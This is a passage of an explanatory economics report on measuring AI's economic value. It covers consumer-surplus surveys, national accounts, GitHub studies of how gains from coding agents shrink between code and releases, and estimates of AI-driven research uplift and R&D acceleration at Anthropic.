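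Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied it to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The economists then fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here p is the sum offered, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. The median valuation is the sum at which half the users accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the opposite curve, the share who refuse, from $0 to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly consumer surplus:

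| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

For comparison, consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. A later survey raised the estimated surplus to $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. All of the increase since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

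The gap between the mean and the median shows how much the total depends on a small group. About 12% of users refused $500, and they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean (0.12 × $500). That $60 depends on the highest offer the economists chose. If the economists had offered up to $1,000 and all of these users had still refused, the mean would have been about $60 higher. Many other users value chatbots very little. In an earlier survey, 44% would have given them up for a month for $1, according to slides by Collis, one of the method's developers.

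The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Some earlier GDP-B studies were stricter. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economist's blog, describes experiments, including one on Facebook, in which participants might lose access to the service, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. People also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the higher figure the right one for a product people already use, but it makes the gap with revenue look larger than a survey about willingness to pay would.

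Adding the surplus to GDP could count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. If a consultant values a chatbot because it helps them earn more, their income already includes part of that value. The estimate could also be too low, since the survey question covers losing AI for only one month, and a user who has come to rely on it might value a year of access at more than twelve times as much. The estimate omits harms such as the loss of skills.

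Whatever its exact level, consumer surplus has grown much more slowly than the benchmark-adjusted volume of AI output. In the year to July 2026 it rose by 58%, mostly because more people used AI and valued it more. Korinek and McKelvey's measure of inference output rose about 39-fold in each of the two years before 2026. The periods and users differ, and much of the inference serves businesses, but these differences could hardly explain so large a gap. More likely, extra answers and quality soon stop adding much value, as with the letter writer's faster processor.

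### AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling GDP, and its 2025 version is the first to mention AI. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the SNA's chapter on digitalization, classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately within that category. The standard also recognizes data as an asset, usually valued at what it cost to produce.

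Suppose a retailer's staff build a forecasting model for $2 million, including $500,000 for training data that the firm can reuse. The accounts record $1.5 million of investment in software and $500,000 in data. If the retailer instead rents a similar model by the month, the accounts record the fees as an intermediate input, not as investment. The same technology can therefore count as investment in one firm and only as a cost in another.

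Some AI systems improve as people use them. Under the draft, statisticians record no investment for these improvements, because the cost is likely to be small, but they may assume that the software will last longer. The guidance note behind these rules, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, says that improvements in a rented system should appear as a fall in the subscription price. To follow this advice, statisticians would need a quality-adjusted price index like Korinek and McKelvey's, which would raise the same questions about benchmarks.

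GDP still does not count people's use of free services. The draft proposes an extended account that shows what household consumption would be if it included the free services of online platforms.

Carol Corrado, an economist who studies intangible investment, calls a separate category for AI software "next to useless" in her *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025), because companies have built AI into existing products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. A statistician would have to decide whether an office program with a built-in assistant is AI software or just a better office program. Corrado would rather build hedonic price indexes for software from the many versions on sale, with and without AI features.

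Coyle and Poquiz find further gaps. Surveys usually ask whether a firm has adopted AI but not how much it uses or spends. Two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but this figure gives the same weight to a firm where one employee is trying AI as to a firm that has automated its customer service. The computers that serve a firm may be in several countries, which makes it hard to say where production takes place. And if sellers use AI to set a different price for each customer, there is no single price to use in a price index.

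Their most far-reaching objection is that the accounts record what firms buy and sell, while AI may mainly change how firms work. They compare AI with the steam engine. During the Industrial Revolution, statistics on inputs and outputs would have shown growing sales of engines and cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Seeing that would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers. For AI, they suggest surveys of which tasks people do and how long these take. Corrado agrees that such data would be useful, but defends the existing framework. If AI lowers a firm's costs, the saving will appear in TFP whether or not anyone has recorded how the firm achieved it.

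Several economists propose AI satellite accounts, which are supplementary tables that leave GDP unchanged. Korinek and McKelvey would include spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output. Brookings' *Counting AI* would also subtract costs that GDP omits, such as weaker cybersecurity and the losses of writers and artists whose work AI companies use without payment. Since new accounts take years to develop, the paper proposes an interim index based on the tokens that AI providers already meter, broken down by industry and region to show where firms use AI most heavily. But tokens are an input, so an industry whose agents keep rereading the same files would rank above one whose agents finish quickly.

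## From lines of code to software people use

Token counts describe what goes into AI work. In software, economists can also track the output, because developers keep dated records of nearly every step from the first line of code to the published program. These records show how much of an increase in the amount of code written carries through to the software that reaches users.

### The production chain

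Suppose a developer adds rain alerts to a weather app. She writes 300 lines of code in four files and saves them in three commits. Each commit records a change with a description, and she can undo it later. She then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to check the code and merge it into the project's main version. Users first get the alerts a few weeks later, when the team publishes release 2.4, which also contains five other changes.

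Each stage bundles units from the one before, so there are always fewer releases than lines of code. But if a team keeps working the same way, all the counts should grow at the same rate. When lines double and releases don't, either each release contains more code or some of the code was never released.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers along this chain on GitHub, the main platform for hosting software projects. (Mert Demirer also co-wrote the study of AI prices on OpenRouter.) They compared three generations of tools:

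- Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022 as Copilot, suggests code while the developer types.
- Supervised agents, such as Claude Code run on the developer's own computer, carry out a task while the developer watches and approves the changes.
- Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex run remotely, take on a task, work alone and return with a pull request.

To find out when each person began using a tool, the economists used confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and public traces left by other tools. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first commit to such a file gives an approximate starting date.

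People often pick up a new tool just as they are getting busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. The economists therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools, using that developer's records from one year earlier. The match had to be active on the corresponding date and to have made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before it. They went back a year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared how far each of the two had moved from their own earlier average:

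effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

If the adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 while the match goes from 4 to 5, the effect is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, or 125%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over. Most people who adopt autonomous agents also use supervised ones, so the economists credited work in the autonomous agents' own pull requests to those agents and the rest to supervised agents.

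### Effects at each stage

| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none by definition | 30% |

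Some of the paper's best-known figures are for supervised agents alone, which led to 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Others, the increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases, are cumulative over all three generations of AI tools. The cumulative figures add up separate estimates, with autocomplete measured on people who subscribed in 2022 and agents on people who adopted them in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing to the 30% because they cannot publish a release themselves.

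Activity across all of GitHub fits the pattern. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of public commits. Starting in early 2025, merged pull requests rose well above their earlier trend, and new projects also rose, but by less.

Some of the growth in lines is probably padding, since agents tend to write wordy code. But wordiness can't explain the 109% rise in commits or the 20% rise in releases, because neither count depends on code length.

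### How reliable the estimates are

Adopters and their matches followed almost the same path in the 11 weeks before adoption, which suggests that the comparison is fair. The estimated effect of autocomplete on commits is also consistent with earlier field experiments, which found that it made developers about 26% more productive.

Demirer and colleagues also checked their results by applying their method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no clear lasting rise in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software with everything it needs to run, changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases. Because Docker may itself make people more productive, the economists treat its result as an upper limit on how much of their estimates could come from busy spells. The estimates for supervised agents are far above that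 limit for lines and commits, but less clearly above it for releases (20% against 12%). The estimates for autocomplete are barely above the limit, and its estimated effect on releases is slightly smaller than Docker's.

The percentages are also averages over people, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. The paper reports a second set of estimates for supervised agents that shows how much this matters. It splits developers into ten groups by how much of each thing they produced before adoption:

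| Increase with supervised agents | Fifth-highest tenth | Second-highest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 131% | 14% | −3% |
| Commits | 66% | 25% | 12% |
| Pull requests | 63% | 26% | 9% |
| Releases | 19% | 10% | −1% |

The huge increases in lines of code came from people who had written little code before. Among the more active developers, lines grew no faster than pull requests, but releases still grew more slowly than pull requests. The economists conclude that gains shrink along the chain at every level of activity, but for the most active developers they shrink only in the later stages.

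The release count also has three weaknesses, each of which could make the effect on releases look too small. It counts how many of the projects a developer recently worked on published at least one release that week, regardless of who published it. A single adopter in a team of twenty can do little to speed up the team's schedule, and a project that moves from weekly to daily releases shows no change. The method also requires a nonzero earlier average, which leaves only about 14,000 of roughly 121,000 agent adoptions and excludes anyone whose first release was made possible by AI.

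Results also differ between tools. Releases rose by about 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among Codex users. The economists can't say whether the difference reflects the tools or the people who chose them.

Even a perfect count of releases would have the same problem as the research firm's count of reports, because a release that fixes one typo counts as much as one that adds rain alerts.

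### The CES function

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that gives output as a function of inputs. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before, x, with effort at the stage itself, e. For pull requests, x is the supply of commits and e is mostly the work of integrating and checking them. Economists often use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function for such cases:

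y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here y is the stage's output and α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of x relative to e. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a producer who minimizes costs changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Car bodies and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because extra wheels can't replace a missing body. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high elasticity. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits output.

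Now suppose an AI tool multiplies x by a factor A while effort stays the same. The new output is

[α·A^ρ·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

To find the growth factor, divide this by the old output. It helps to write θ for the share of the first term in the old sum:

θ = α·x^ρ ÷ [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]

The division then gives the pass-through formula:

growth factor of the stage's output = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

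If x rises by 1%, the stage's output rises by about θ percent, where θ is the upstream weight.

In this example, σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, and the upstream weight is 0.5. If the amount of code doubles, A^ρ is 2^−3, or 0.125. The sum in brackets is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and 0.5625^(−1/3) is 1.21, so the next stage's output rises by 21%. For the 741% increase, A is 8.41 and A^−3 is almost zero, so the result is close to 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Output therefore rises by about 26%, which is the most that any increase in code could produce.

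| Increase in the next stage's output (θ = 0.5) | Code doubles | 741% more code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| σ = 0.5 | 33% | 79% | 100% |
| σ = 2 | 46% | 280% | no limit |

With σ = 2, extra code can largely replace effort at the next stage, and enough code can raise output to any level. The elasticity matters much less for small changes in code than for large ones. Doubling the code raises output by 21% to 46%, depending on the elasticity, while 741% more code raises it by 26% to 280%. A firm can therefore benefit from a modest increase in code but gain very little more from a tenfold increase.

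### Weak links

The idea that one poor step can hold back a whole process is older than AI agents. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, holds that every task has to go right for a product to keep its full value. If ten tasks each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time, and making one of them perfect raises that to just 39%. In 2011 Charles Jones made a related argument about whole economies. He argued that because inputs are complementary, problems in a few "weak links", such as electricity supply, hold down output everywhere else.

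Jones has since applied the argument to AI and finds that fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). Demirer and colleagues show that their formula gives the same limit when σ is 0.5. Under this limit, automating tasks that account for half of spending would at most double output, however cheap those tasks became.

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it can be sped up. A review on the blog Muratbuffalo, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applies the law to the growth in commits and releases. It finds that AI speeds up about 35% of the work in each of the three generations, so even instant coding would raise releases by only about 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 is 1.54). The agreement across generations is weaker evidence than it seems, because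 the third figure uses cumulative totals that include the first two generations.

The review also objects that software development isn't a linear process. A single commit may alter fifty files, and developers move back and forth between stages. Much of the work that delays a product is missing from the chain. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews and compliance among the things that keep features unfinished while the number of commits and pull requests rises.

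### Why the point of entry matters

To estimate σ and θ, Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They assumed the same two values at every stage, put in the 228% increase in lines, and looked for the pair that best reproduced the increases further along. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. Applying the formula stage by stage with these values gives:

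| Increase | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents if they only wrote lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula fits autocomplete fairly well, but its predictions for supervised agents are much too low. The economists attribute this to agents doing more than writing lines. The agents also edit many files at once and help developers prepare commits and pull requests, so part of their contribution enters the chain later and passes through fewer stages.

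The loss over several stages can be calculated by multiplying the upstream weights. There are five steps between lines and releases, each with a weight of 0.75, so the combined weight is 0.75^5, or 0.237. Unlimited code would therefore raise releases by a factor of (1 − 0.237)^(−1/3), or 1.09. A tool that enters at the pull request has only two steps left, with a combined weight of 0.75², or 0.5625. It needs to raise pull requests by only 20% to get the same 9% increase in releases. Doubling them would raise releases by 25%. A firm could therefore gain more from a tool that makes pull requests modestly easier to complete than from a faster code writer, even if the code writer has a far larger effect on its own stage.

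These results depend on the assumption that human effort at every later stage stays fixed. In practice, a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time testing, and more of the gain would then reach users. The estimate of 0.25 also depends on the autocomplete figures, which are hard to distinguish from Docker's, and on the assumption that turning lines into files works like turning projects into releases. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. It is stronger evidence that code and later human work are complements than it is for any particular value.

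### More apps, but not more use

A release on GitHub may have no users. To get closer to consumers, Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces:

| | New products per month, earlier | New products per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | about 60,000 |
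| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge | a few hundred | no acceleration |

Growth in the Chrome store began in 2024, before agents were common. Developers on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, may use AI less.

For the first three stores, the economists also added up how much people used each month's new products in their first three months. They measured use by ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish download numbers, and by installations for the other two. If the additional apps had found users, these totals should have grown along with the number of apps. The totals stayed roughly level in the Apple and Google stores between 2024 and 2025, and continued an earlier decline in the Chrome store.

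Two explanations fit these facts, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell them apart with their data. The additional apps may be worse, because AI has made it easier to publish an app but not to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) reports that nine in ten of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source applications had at least one security vulnerability, although a fair comparison would need the same figure for human-written programs. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users have no more time or attention for them. Search rankings and recommendations can show only so many products, so each app gets fewer users as more are published.

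Flat total use doesn't prove that consumers gained nothing. Someone who replaces a general fitness app with one designed for rowers may be better off without spending more time on apps. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because a growing share of new products fail to find even a small audience. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

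The number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. Suppose monthly releases on the App Store doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number that reached ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. The paper's percentages are therefore compatible with consumers having more small but useful apps to choose from.

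GitHub engineer Sean Goedecke found a similar pattern in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects* (2026). Goedecke compared products from 2022–24 with those from 2025–26 in about twenty marketplaces and plugin directories that publish installation counts. For NVDA, a program that reads the screen aloud for blind users, the number of new add-ons with more than 1,000 downloads a little more than doubled, but the number with more than 10,000 didn't change. The number of new Steam games with over a hundred reviews rose by about 60%. Google Play and WordPress plugins did not follow the pattern. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show that AI caused the growth. Still, many of these products serve small groups with specific needs, and a few thousand extra users for each would barely change an app store's total.

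Total downloads and the number of new apps can therefore both mislead, because neither measures consumer surplus. An app that nobody opens adds as much to the number of apps as a popular one does. In total downloads, an app that a blind user relies on every day counts the same as one that somebody tries once and deletes.

### Software the study could not see

The developer data cover only public projects. Using internal GitHub records from November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their public traces identified 24% of all users of autonomous agents. Among those users, 73% of agent use was public, so the data give a fairly full picture of them but not of people who work only on private code. The study has no direct measure of software quality, and the app stores leave out programs that companies buy from each other or build for themselves, such as an airline's scheduling system that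 might save millions of dollars. The data also contain no working hours, so the results show output per developer, not per hour.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of this gap. They studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Assistants and agents both increased coding, but the gains didn't fully carry over into software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and more often ended in a request for changes. The agreement is useful because they used different data and studied whole firms, where much of the valuable but invisible software is made.

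### When agents take over later stages

The pass-through formula assumes that only one input grows. If agents doubled the code and also did enough reviewing to double the effective effort at the next stage, that stage's output would double instead of rising by 21%. The elasticity would still be 0.25, but it wouldn't affect the result because both inputs would have grown in the same proportion.

Agents already do some of the work that comes after writing code. In the GitHub data, autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% and commits by only 34%, the reverse of the usual order, because they open pull requests themselves. Better models also help. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Most of the data on agents therefore describe models that are now out of date. According to MIT Sloan's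 *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers expect AI to address the bottlenecks they found as it improves.

Some evidence suggests that review can change quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company with a "2x mandate" for its developers. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. Yet the company merged about the same share of changes as before, and developers later reversed about the same share. If much more faulty code had been getting through, reversals should eventually have risen, although they reflect only the faults that somebody notices.

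AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes a more complete conversion at A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives. Agents built its new platform from the first commit, and other agents check each change in a ten-stage review. In ten months the team produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822. The account doesn't compare this team with an ordinary one, and merged pull requests measure a step between writing code and people using the software. But it shows that a team can now automate much of the work that limited developers in 2025. Output would then be limited by deciding what to build and finding people who want to use it, which agents have so far done less to speed up.

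## Inferring productivity from code volume and from time saved

A team like the one at A Place for Mom builds software for its own company, so outsiders can't judge its work by sales or app-store ratings. They often have only two figures: how much code the team writes and how much time its members save. Researchers have tried to estimate productivity from each figure, but the estimates depend on which tasks the figure covers and on what people do with the hours that AI frees.

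### Anthropic's code figures

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October 2026 that daily code per engineer reached more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter.

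Merged code is a better sign of useful work than code that an agent has merely written, but Anthropic still calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

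### From code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, asked what an eightfold rise in code implies about researchers' overall productivity, since they also spend time thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. He calls this overall gain researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher three times as fast at all their work.

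Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which is the CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With this function, they keep dividing their time in the same way however fast coding becomes. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work therefore doesn't change. When code grows by a factor M, research output grows by

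uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. If coding took up 30% of the time before AI, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

The elasticity could be anything, so Kwa also worked out the general case. When σ isn't 1, researchers move time into or out of coding as it gets faster. Let g be the factor by which AI raises the code written per hour of coding, and U the uplift. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way both before and after AI, then

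U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For any assumed σ, however, the two equations together give both g and U. The table shows Kwa's results for M = 8, along with the results of the same formulas for M = 45, all with β = 0.5:

| σ | Share of time on coding, M = 8 | Uplift, M = 8 | Share of time on coding, M = 45 | Uplift, M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
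| 0.5 | 17% | 2.75 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 2.80 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.83 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.91 | 96% | 12.2 |

For M = 8, the uplift hardly changes with σ. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding from half of their time to 17%. To write eight times as much code, they then need to produce 23 times as much per hour of coding as before. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding and need to produce only 4.8 times as much per hour.

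Kwa explains the near-agreement with an approximation that holds when σ is close to 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The two terms in square brackets are opposite effects of a higher σ. Researchers spend more time coding, so a given rise in code must come from a smaller speed-up per hour, which lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on ln M. But a given speed-up is also worth more because code can substitute for other work, which raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the square of ln M. The effects cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

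When code has grown 45-fold, the second effect is much larger than the first. The bracket is 3.4 instead of 0.08, so raising σ by 0.1 raises the estimated uplift by about 9%. An outsider who knows how much code has grown, but not what σ is, can't tell an uplift of 4 from one of 12. The assumption about β also matters more. When σ is 1, a β of 0.3 gives an uplift of 3.1, and a β of 0.7 gives 14.4.

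A record of how researchers spend their time would narrow this range considerably. If they spent 4% of it on coding, σ would be near 0.5, and if they spent nearly all of it, σ would be 2 or more. Kwa uses this reasoning to rule out low values at M = 8. A σ of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers spend 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. A σ of zero is impossible because researchers would then need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would free only the half of the day that coding used to take, so other work could at most double, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code.

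### Verbosity, barely useful code and misallocated time

These calculations treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. Kwa gives three reasons why the 2026 line might be worth less.

The first is verbosity. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in equivalent code and an uplift of about 2.1. He doubts that the correction should be much bigger. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. In his experience newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise must have another cause. But he concedes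 that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

AI also makes it easy to write code with new functions that contribute little. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. The model already accounts for some of this, since it treats each additional line as worth less than the last when σ is low. A further discount is justified only if researchers write more of this code than the model predicts. They might, because they allocate their time badly, which is Kwa's third reason. The formulas assume that researchers always choose the work that advances research most, but in practice they may code more because it has become fun or because company policy encourages it.

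The corrections multiply, so if AI code takes 1.5 times as many lines and half of it is nearly worthless, the factor of 8 falls to 2.7 and the uplift falls to 1.6. Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. That version gave an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7 before any correction for verbosity.

The estimate could also be too low, because the model assumes that AI does nothing for the rest of a researcher's work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. His calculation is most useful for showing how large the corrections would have to be to bring the uplift below 2. It can't show whether they are that large, and the company has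 not published the data on verbosity and usefulness that would help answer this.

Those corrections matter even more for the jump from 8 to 45 times. With σ = 1, that jump would mean that the typical researcher became more than twice as productive within about three months. It is more likely that many of the extra lines in the third quarter were wordier or less useful than earlier ones.

### Two elasticities

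Kwa argues that σ is at least about 0.5, while Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for the software chain. These numbers may not conflict, because they concern different inputs. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity relates the work arriving at a stage, such as commits, to the effort of checking it. Kwa's relates a researcher's code to the rest of that researcher's work, and the output is research instead of released software.

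The models also treat saved time differently. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move the hours they save on coding into other work. If σ is 0.25 in both models, both inputs start with equal weight, and code grows eightfold, output rises by a factor of 1.26 with other effort fixed and about 2.5 when people can move their time, because they can spend nearly the whole day on the work that is now scarce.

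A firm's gain from faster coding therefore depends partly on who saves the time. If one group writes the code and another reviews it, the firm gains less from the same tool than if each engineer does both, unless the firm changes people's jobs.

### The pace of AI progress

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift wouldn't say how fast a company's AI models are improving, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

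pace of progress ≈ (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth factor of computing power)^0.45

If researchers speed up and nothing else does, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code.

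METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, gives a more direct estimate. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

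The main measurement was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

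It is possible to check roughly whether this fits the growth in code. The table uses Kwa's figures for code in the first three quarters and the securities filing's for the last, and assumes that β is 0.5, that σ is 1, and that computing power makes no difference to the acceleration:

| | Code per person, relative to the old level | Researcher uplift | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
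| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Third quarter | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The average pace over the four quarters is 1.9, the same as METR's benchmark estimate. The match is partly luck, since a β of 0.3 would give 1.4 and a β of 0.7 would give 2.5. The calculation also leaves out verbosity and any help AI gives with work other than coding. Still, it shows that a 45-fold rise in code is compatible with a doubling of the pace of progress, because each step from code to research to better models reduces the multiple.

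METR's evidence has serious limits. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that it would not help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and the METR team had some disagreements (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

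Public wording can also hide how close an estimate is to a threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

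The assessment covers tasks that a computer can grade, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to messier work. Code volume, researcher uplift, the pace of model improvement and customers' gains from the better models are four separate quantities.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The other approach infers productivity from time saved. If AI lets people finish the same work in half the hours, they could in principle produce twice as much. The cleanest way to measure the time saved is a randomized trial, and the best known is METR's from early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

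Developers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. The result applies to early 2025 tools and to people working on code they knew well, so it is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The gap between estimated and measured time still matters because so many later figures come from asking people how much time they save.

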